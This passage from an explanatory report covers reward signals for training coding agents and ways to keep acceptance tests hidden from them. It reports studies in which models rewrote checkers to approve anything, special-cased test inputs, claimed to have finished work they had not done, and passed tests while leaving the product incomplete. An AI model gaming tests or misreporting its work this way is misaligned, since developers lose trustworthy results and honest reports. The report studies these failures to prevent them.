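| Correct, with the developer's name | 0.8 | 1 |
| Correct, with another name | 0.8 | 0 |
| Wrong, but right on the tested inputs | 0.1 | 1 |
| Wrong in another way | 0.1 | 0 |

With random errors, both kinds of correct attempt earn far more reward than both kinds of wrong attempt. With repeated errors, a wrong patch that happens to pass the tests earns more than a correct patch with an unexpected name, so training makes the wrong patch more likely and the correct one less likely.

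*a* and *b* are also no longer fixed properties of the tests, because the model can change them. It can raise its reward by solving more tasks, by having fewer correct solutions rejected by strict tests, or by getting more wrong solutions accepted. If it solves half its tasks, raising *b* from 0.1 to 0.24 adds 0.07 to the average reward. Solving another 10% of the tasks would add the same amount, but may be harder.

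*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) calls tests taken from GitHub projects "often overly specific", as the audits of SWE-bench also found. How training on these tests affects a model is harder to predict. The model might learn to follow a project's naming conventions more closely, which is good practice, but it might also learn to make changes nobody requested in case a test checks for them.

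Benchmarks scored by similar tests can't easily reveal such habits. If SWE-bench's tests have the same faults as the training tests, a habit that raises the reward will also raise the benchmark score. Developers could look for these habits by having engineers review patches from before and after training, much as METR had maintainers review patches.

### How a few bad examples spread

Khalifa and colleagues built Countdown-Code to study how models learn to cheat. The model can see and edit the tests, so Countdown-Code shows what training can do when the reward is easy to exploit, a problem that hidden tests are supposed to prevent.

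In each task, the model has to combine some numbers into a formula that equals a target, such as 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. It can rewrite both the file for its formula and the file with the code that checks the formula. The reward depends on whether the check passes. The researchers separately verify the formula against the original numbers and target, but they never use this result in training.

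Eight models went through reinforcement learning directly. Two learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the game. In a second experiment, models first imitated 15,599 attempts by OpenAI's o4-mini. All of these had passed the check, but about 1.2% had cheated, mostly after o4-mini failed to find a solution. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B then also learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, and Qwen2.5-7B cheated in 96% of its final attempts. Both models became worse at solving the game honestly. Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated, despite the same training.

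The first stage also affected how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the check to approve anything, as o4-mini had done in some of its attempts. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat without any examples, changed the target to a number it could reach.

Khalifa and colleagues next trained three small models on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% showed cheating. With 5%, the models began cheating later, and two of them also ended up cheating less. Qwen2.5-3B cheated in about 19% to 52% of its attempts after this training, compared with 60% after reinforcement learning alone. Imitating mostly honest examples may have reduced this model's cheating, but the evidence is weak because the two experiments used different training data.

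Some of the cheating carried over to ordinary programming problems with visible and hidden tests. The table gives the cheating rates among solutions that passed the visible tests.

| Model | HumanEval, before training | HumanEval, after training | LeetCode problems, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 38% | 14% |

Qwen3-8B cheated in 3% of such solutions on HumanEval after the imitation stage and in 17% after reinforcement learning. When the visible tests for a function that sums squares expected 6 for the list 1, 2, 3 and 14 for the list 1, 4, 9, the model wrote code that returned those answers for those lists and 0 for everything else. The models had never practised special-casing in the number game, so they had apparently learned something more general than one trick. However, the HumanEval prompt closely resembled the training prompt.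 Both included a solution file, a test file and a statement that only a pass would earn a reward. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the models would also cheat on a task that looks different.

Removing the cheating examples before the first stage worked best of the methods tried. Qwen2.5-7B then hardly ever cheated and solved about 78% of the problems honestly. Reducing the reward for cheating lowered the model's cheating rate on HumanEval from 38% to as little as 15%. Two prompts that forbade cheating suppressed it, but the stricter one also reduced honest solutions to zero.

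A harness with hidden tests would have blocked both tricks the models learned in the number game, since it grades with its own copy of the tests. Khalifa and colleagues leave open whether training on a few bad examples has similar effects when models can't see the tests. Some wrong attempts will still pass any filter based on hidden tests. Most of these are probably honest mistakes, which may be less harmful to imitate than deliberate cheating.

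### Partial credit in CoHARL

CoHARL trains a model while Claude Opus 4.7 repeatedly rewrites the part of the harness that runs the agent, such as its prompts and tools. The part that grades the agent stays fixed. The training tasks date from before 2026, and the main evaluation uses 110 tasks from after March 2026.

| What changed | 110 new tasks | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Qwen3.5-35B-A3B) | 17.3% | 44.2% |
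| Agent software only | 21.2% | 52.0% |
| Model only | 20.3% | 49.8% |
| Both | 27.6% | 59.8% |

Reinforcement learning alone raised the score on the new tasks by three points, or about ten of 330 attempts, which could be chance. Changing both raised it by more than ten points. But each result comes from a single training run, and the paper gives no confidence intervals.

For evaluation, CoHARL uses SWE-bench's all-or-nothing rule. For training, it gives partial credit. Let *F* be the share of fail-to-pass tests that pass and *P* the share of pass-to-pass tests that still pass. The main part of the reward is:

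1.5 × (0.9*F* + 0.1*P*)

An agent that submits its work can earn up to 0.175 more for giving one properly formatted command at a time, inspecting the code before editing it, and running a test or check afterwards. Very long attempts lose up to 0.1.

Applied to some invented attempts, the formula gives these rewards, assuming the agent earns all the points for habits and has no length penalty:

| Attempt | All-or-nothing reward | CoHARL's training reward |
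|---|---|---|
| Passes every test | 1 | 1.675 |
| Passes every fail-to-pass test but breaks 10% of the others | 0 | 1.660 |
| Passes half the fail-to-pass tests and breaks nothing | 0 | 1.000 |
| Fixes nothing and breaks nothing | 0 | 0.325 |

Partial credit lets the model learn from a group of attempts even when none fully succeeds. It helps less when a task has only one fail-to-pass test, as the median SWE-bench task does. However, breaking a tenth of the old tests lowers the reward by only 0.015, even though it would make the patch fail the evaluation and probably cause problems for the project's users. An agent can also earn the habit points by running a test and ignoring the result.

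All-or-nothing rewards avoid these problems, and they worked for DeepSWE-Preview, but they require tasks the model sometimes solves. The evidence doesn't show whether they are better overall than partial credit, because the systems differ in their models, tasks and amount of training. A developer could start with partial credit and switch to all-or-nothing rewards once the model regularly solves whole tasks.

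Letting a model rewrite the agent's software creates another risk, since a revision might expose the hidden tests to the agent. CoHARL starts with software that withholds the tests, and an automatic check rejects revisions that seem to restore access. Chen and colleagues found no such access in the five revisions accepted in their main run. In a separate search, the check rejected all six proposals. The researchers caution that their inspection can't rule out every other way for information to leak.

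### Adding a judge or a learned verifier

Another way to distinguish between attempts that all fail or all pass is to have a language model score them. The scorer can be an ordinary model acting as a judge or a learned verifier, which developers train to score attempts, usually on examples labelled by whether they passed the hidden tests.

Learned verifiers first proved useful for choosing among finished attempts. Pan and colleagues used one to pick from 16 attempts per task, which raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 20.6% to 32.0%. At least one of the 16 passed on 42.8% of tasks, so the verifier often picked a failing attempt when a passing one was available.

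Jain and colleagues compared a verifier with tests written by another agent. With 26 attempts per task, the tests alone reached 43.7%, the verifier alone 42.8%, and the two together 51.0%. Each compensated for a weakness of the other. On most tasks, fewer than a fifth of the tests separated the best correct patches from the best wrong ones, so many patches tied. The verifier could break ties, but it gave a lot of weight to what the agent claimed about its own work. In one example, it approved a wrong patch after the agent wrote "Great! The fix works."

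Such claims may be a useful clue when the agent has no reason to exaggerate. If the same verifier supplied the training reward, the agent would learn to make them more often. Something like this may have happened in an early pilot for CoHARL, in which a small model was rewarded by a mixture of tests and a judge. Within ten steps, the rate of "fabricated completion", which apparently means claiming to have finished work that wasn't done, rose from 31% to 78%. The judge is the likely cause, since a claim can't make a test pass, but the paper mentions the pilot only briefly and gives no comparison with tests alone. Chen and colleagues used no judge in their main experiments.

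Shum and colleagues had more success with a verifier trained on many attempts. Reinforcement learning that used its scores ended 3 points higher on SWE-bench Verified than training with test results alone. They also found that a verifier can be good at choosing attempts and still be a bad training reward. Two early versions improved results by 4.7 and 4.5 points when used to pick the best attempt. When used as rewards, the first led to steady improvement, but training with the second became unstable and collapsed.

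A verifier used to choose among attempts only has to rank a correct one first, but in training the score of every attempt matters. The second verifier often gave high scores to failed attempts and low scores to successful ones. Its scores were also about three times less reliable as probabilities, so an attempt scored at 0.9 might have much less than a 90% chance of being correct. Developers should therefore check a verifier on all kinds of attempts before using it as a reward.

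A verifier might also reduce the damage from overly strict tests. If its input doesn't include the tests and nothing in the issue suggests the name `get_annotation`, it is unlikely to score a correct patch higher for using that name. But developers train the verifier on test results, so it can learn any fault in the tests that is common across tasks. If the tests often miss a certain kind of mistake, the verifier will learn to accept that mistake too.

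## How can developers keep acceptance tests away from an agent?

An acceptance test checks whether software does what its customer or user asked for, and the result helps decide whether to accept the work. An online shop might test that refunds above €100 wait for a manager's approval. Unit tests check small pieces of code, and programmers write them mainly for their own use. A developer can hide the acceptance tests from a coding agent, as SWE-bench hides its tests.

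A benchmark usually grades each attempt once and records the result. A developer, by contrast, can inspect a failed test and decide it is wrong, explain a vague requirement to the agent, or read the code and find a special case that the tests missed. A false rejection therefore takes some of the developer's time but doesn't distort a published score. The developer can also rerun the tests after each revision, though each result the agent sees reveals a little more about the tests, as repeated scoring does on a benchmark.

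### A separate repository and a separate service

If the acceptance tests are in the same repository as the code, the agent can special-case them even if they are read-only. A workable arrangement keeps them elsewhere:

1. The developer writes a specification with numbered rules. The agent gets this along with the code and the ordinary unit tests, which it can run as often as it likes.
2. The acceptance tests sit in a separate repository that the agent's account can't open.
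3. When the agent submits its code, a separate service copies the code into a clean container and starts the program.
4. The service runs the acceptance tests from a second container, which uses the program as a customer would, for example through its web interface.
5. The service saves the full test output where only the developers can read it.
6. A person or an automatic filter decides what to tell the agent.
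7. Once the tests pass, the developer reviews the code and merges it.

The second container matters because the agent's code runs during the test and could read any test files in its own container. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (Rehan, 2026) describes a similar separation at Fiverr Labs. The hidden tests are in a storage volume that the coding agent's container never loads, and they run in another container after the agent has finished.

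The service also has to keep the tests away from the agent after grading. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), agents worked through a series of requests for the same project. The first version of the experiment ran each request's hidden tests in the agent's own container and saved the container with the tests still in it, so the agent could read them while working on the next request. GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 scored 4 to 5 points higher than in a second version, which graded a throwaway copy. The old tests helped agents avoid breaking earlier work, but they also revealed names and conventions that the next request's tests relied on.

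A benchmark has to keep the agent from seeing tests for finished work, but a developer might want the agent to have them. The agent can run these tests to check that new changes haven't broken earlier work, so the developer can share them and hide only the tests for the next request.

### What to tell the agent after a failure

| Feedback | Help with the repair | What it reveals about the tests |
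|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | the agent has to find the mistake itself | only whether the code passed |
| The violated requirement | the agent knows which rule to reread | which rules the tests check, but not the inputs |
| Full test output | the agent sees an input and what went wrong | inputs and expected answers, which the agent can special-case |

*Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development* (García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues, 2026) compared the two extremes with a third condition, in which agents received no feedback. Seven models wrote control software for five simulated devices, such as a tank with a pump. In all three conditions, the agents could build and test their code before submitting it. Each model attempted each task three times per condition.

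| Feedback from the hidden tests | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | All seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 39 of 105 (37%) |
| Pass or fail | 15 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 48 of 105 (46%) |
| Detailed output | 14 of 15 | 10 of 15 | 56 of 105 (53%) |

The strongest model did almost as well without the feedback, while some weaker ones improved a lot with it. But agents with feedback could also resubmit for up to an hour, and those without it were supposed to submit only once, so part of the gain comes from having more attempts. Because the same hidden tests supplied both the feedback and the final grade, the experiment can't show whether agents that saw the detailed output wrote better code or fitted their code to the tests.

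Nobody in that study got the middle kind of feedback. The closest evidence comes from *FeedbackEval* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which gave five older models faulty code and one chance to repair it. The last column covers 178 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

| Feedback | Repaired, all 572 tasks | Repaired, SWE-bench tasks |
|---|---|---|
| "The code is wrong. Please fix it." | 53.1% | 43.5% |
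| Test output | 57.9% | 47.6% |
| Explanation by a model that had seen the correct solution | 62.9% | 58.4% |
| Explanation by a model that hadn't | 48.8% | 43.4% |

A good explanation helped more than the test output, which suggests that an agent can do without the output if someone tells it what is wrong. But the model that had seen the solution could also hint at the fix, so naming only the violated requirement would probably help less. On average, explanations from the model that hadn't seen the solution led to fewer repairs than simply calling the code wrong.

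A language model is a risky choice for filtering test output. *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) describes a system in which one agent tested web applications and told another what to repair. The testing agent's wrong verdicts led to unnecessary repairs and used up the feedback budget before the coding agent got to the real defects. A simpler option is to label each acceptance test with the number of the rule it checks, so that the service can return the numbers of the violated rules without using a model to interpret the output.

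### Passing the tests without delivering the product

Agents can learn a lot from feedback that reveals no inputs or expected answers. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 rebuild an interactive data table as a library that other programs could use. In 12 of the 18 runs, the agent could run 222 hidden tests at any time and see each test's name and whether it passed.

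Without access to the tests, agents passed between 148 and 189 of them. With access, they passed 221 or 222 in 11 of the 12 runs. In the other run, the agent never used the tests and passed 161.

But in seven of the 11 near-perfect runs, at least one of four main functions, such as sorting or selecting rows, was missing from the library or never used. The tests ran on a demo application that the agent also had to write, and the agent had put the working code there. In one run, all 29 column-resizing tests still passed after the researchers disabled the library's resizing code, so a customer who installed that library without the demo would have got untested code.

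Access to the tests also seems to have replaced the agents' own testing. Claude wrote 10 or 11 files of unit tests in each run without access and none in the six runs with it.

This was one task with a few runs per model, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. A developer could prevent the problem by keeping the demo with the acceptance tests and having the demo call the library. The specification would then have to define the library's interface, because the demo would call specific functions. Reading the code would also have exposed the problem. In one run, the agent reported a finished set of components but had written a single 1,758-line file and no library.

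### A refund limit in two rounds

Suppose a shop wants an agent to program its refunds. The specification has two rules:

1. Pay refunds of €100 or less immediately.
2. Hold refunds of more than €100 until a manager approves them.

The visible unit tests try refunds of €40 and €150. The separate repository has three acceptance tests.

| Acceptance test | Expected result | Round one | Round two |
|---|---|---|---|
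| €100 | paid | held | paid |
| €100.01 | held | held | held |
| €60, then another €60 on the same order | second refund held | second refund paid | second refund held |

In round one, the agent pays a refund only `if amount < 100`. Both unit tests pass, but two of the acceptance tests fail. The service could now send the agent one of three messages about the first failure:

- **Pass or fail:** "Not accepted."
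- **The violated requirement:** "The code violates rule 1."
- **Full test output:** "Refund of €100.00: expected paid, got held."

Before anything goes to the agent, the developer reads the full output. The first failure is the agent's mistake, since rule 1 clearly includes €100. The other is the developer's, because neither rule forbids staff to avoid the limit by splitting a refund. On a benchmark, this would be an underspecified task, and the agent would simply fail. Here the developer adds a third rule and tells the agent about it, along with the violation of rule 1:

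3. Before applying the limit, add any refunds already paid on the same order.

In round two, the agent changes `<` to `<=` and compares the total with the limit. All three tests pass, and the developer reads the change and merges it.

With only "Not accepted", the agent might have found its first mistake by rereading the rules, but it could not have worked out rule 3. The full output could have misled it into holding every second refund on an order, because one test had two €60 refunds. That would pass all three tests, but it would also hold a €20 refund that followed another €20 refund, whereas the written rule covers both cases.

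### Scenarios at StrongDM

StrongDM, a company that sells software for managing access to computer systems, published the best-known account of hidden acceptance tests in everyday development. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, its co-founder McCarthy (2026) describes a team of three that started in July 2025 and leaves all programming to agents, with no one on the team writing or reviewing code.

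According to McCarthy, tests alone were not enough because agents took shortcuts such as `return true`, which passes a narrow test whatever the input. Agents could also rewrite any test stored with the code. The team switched to "scenarios", which describe what a user does from start to finish. It often stores these outside the codebase. A language model judges the results, and the team measures what share of the attempts would probably satisfy the user.

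The team's software connects to services such as Slack and Jira, so agents built imitations of six such services for testing. The team can run thousands of scenarios per hour against the imitations without overloading the real services.

The software developer and blogger Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, compares hidden scenarios to aggressive testing by an outside quality team, a practice he calls expensive but highly effective. He visited StrongDM's team in October 2025 and saw working demos. McCarthy advises spending at least $1,000 per engineer per day on AI models, but Willison finds StrongDM's approach far less interesting if it really adds $20,000 a month per engineer.

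It isn't clear who writes the scenarios. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that no human reviewed the code or wrote the test it passed, which makes it hard to say who is responsible for a failure. StrongDM writes on its blog that people define the scenarios. Both could be partly right. McCarthy shows a tool for selecting and shaping "synthetic" scenarios, which suggests that software drafts at least some of them.

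In a later post, *How to Build Your Own Software Factory* (2026), a member of the team recommends keeping the checks out of the agent's reach. The sample instructions let an agent revise its work once or twice after a failed check. They also let it stop without changing anything or ask a person to clarify the task. The limit on revisions restricts how much the agent can learn about the checks by trial and error, and the other options give it an honest alternative when a task is impossible.

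These are a company's descriptions of its own method. McCarthy gives no defect rates and no comparison with agents that could see the scenarios. Willison's account is independent, but he based it on a visit and the published description, not on measurements.

### The case for showing the tests

Test-driven developers write the tests first and treat them as the clearest statement of what the code should do, so in their view, hiding the tests withholds the best part of the specification. For example, "Refunds up to €100" leaves some doubt about a refund of exactly €100, which a test can remove by checking that the shop pays it.

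Agents benefit from seeing the tests. TDFlow resolved far more SWE-bench tasks with the human-written tests than with its own. In *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), where agents write whole projects from a description, showing them all the tests also raised scores substantially, though scores stayed below 60%. But developers can put some of the information in a test into the specification instead. If the shop wrote "€100 or less", the agent wouldn't need the test to know that exactly €100 counts.

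Hiding tests also slows down debugging. An agent can run a visible test in seconds and see what went wrong, but for a hidden test it has to submit its code and wait for the service, and perhaps for a person. If the hidden test is wrong, the agent can't point out the mistake.

Two sets of tests also take more work to maintain. If the shop raises its limit to €200, someone has to update the specification, the unit tests and the acceptance tests. An outdated acceptance test would reject correct code until a developer noticed.

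Developers could ask another agent to write the hidden tests, but agents aren't very good at this yet. In *TestSuiteBench* (2026), agents wrote complete sets of tests for 165 applications from their specifications alone. The best agent's tests caught 55% of the faults the researchers had planted, and four of the six agents caught less than 40%. About 12% of the tests were invalid. Developers would have to check such tests before relying on them, which reduces the work this saves.

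### Visible examples with hidden variations

Developers can show the agent an example of each rule and hide other cases of the same rule. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long programming tasks, uses a similar compromise. Most of its tasks come with checks that agents can use freely, while stricter hidden checks determine the score. The paper argues that if all the tests were hidden, the instructions might have to be overly specific to make up for the missing feedback.

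After round two, the shop's tests could look like this:

| Rule | Visible example | Hidden variations |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay €100 or less | €40 | €0.01; €100 |
| 2. Hold more than €100 | €150 | €100.01; €5,000 |
| 3. Add earlier refunds | €60, then €60 | €20, then €20; €100, then €0.01; €30 four times |

The hidden cases are fair because the rules determine every answer. They can also combine features, as SpecBench's hidden tests do. For example, a case could include a refund in another currency if the specification explains how to convert it.

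A script can generate many of these variations by picking new amounts for each run and calculating the right answers from the rules. Nobody then has to maintain a long list, and if the limit changes, the developer updates it in only one place. But a script that picks random amounts from €0.01 to €200 will choose the boundary, exactly €100, only once in 20,000 tries on average, so the developer should add that case by hand.

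Rehan tested this kind of split with software that answers customers or approves expenses. The coding agent wrote instructions for a language model instead of ordinary program code, and revised them until the visible tests passed. The visible tests covered the main case for each branch of the specification, and the hidden tests included reworded requests and borderline values, such as an order exactly at the refund limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did all the work, including writing both sets of tests.

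| Version of the specification | Runs that passed all visible tests | Hidden tests passed in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 11 of 12 | 97% |
| Revised, with new requirements | 7 of 12 | 78% |

Since these runs passed every visible test, the visible-hidden gap was about 3 points for the original specifications and 22 for the revised ones. Some hidden-test failures may be due to faulty tests, because Rehan found that the model sometimes wrote tests that contradicted each other. A typical run took 30 to 60 minutes and cost $2 to $3.

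Rehan didn't repeat the experiment with all the tests visible, so it doesn't show whether hiding some of them improved the results. García-Carrasco and colleagues varied the feedback from hidden tests, and Ma and colleagues varied access to them, but neither study compared hidden and fully visible acceptance tests in a team's everyday work. The case for hiding tests in everyday work still rests mainly on benchmark experiments and companies' descriptions of their own methods.

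For everyday use, Rehan recommends moving a hidden test to the visible set once it fails, so that the agent can use it to make the repair. The developer should then write a new hidden variation that tests the same rule. Otherwise, the hidden set shrinks each time a test fails, and no hidden test remains to check whether the repair works for other inputs.
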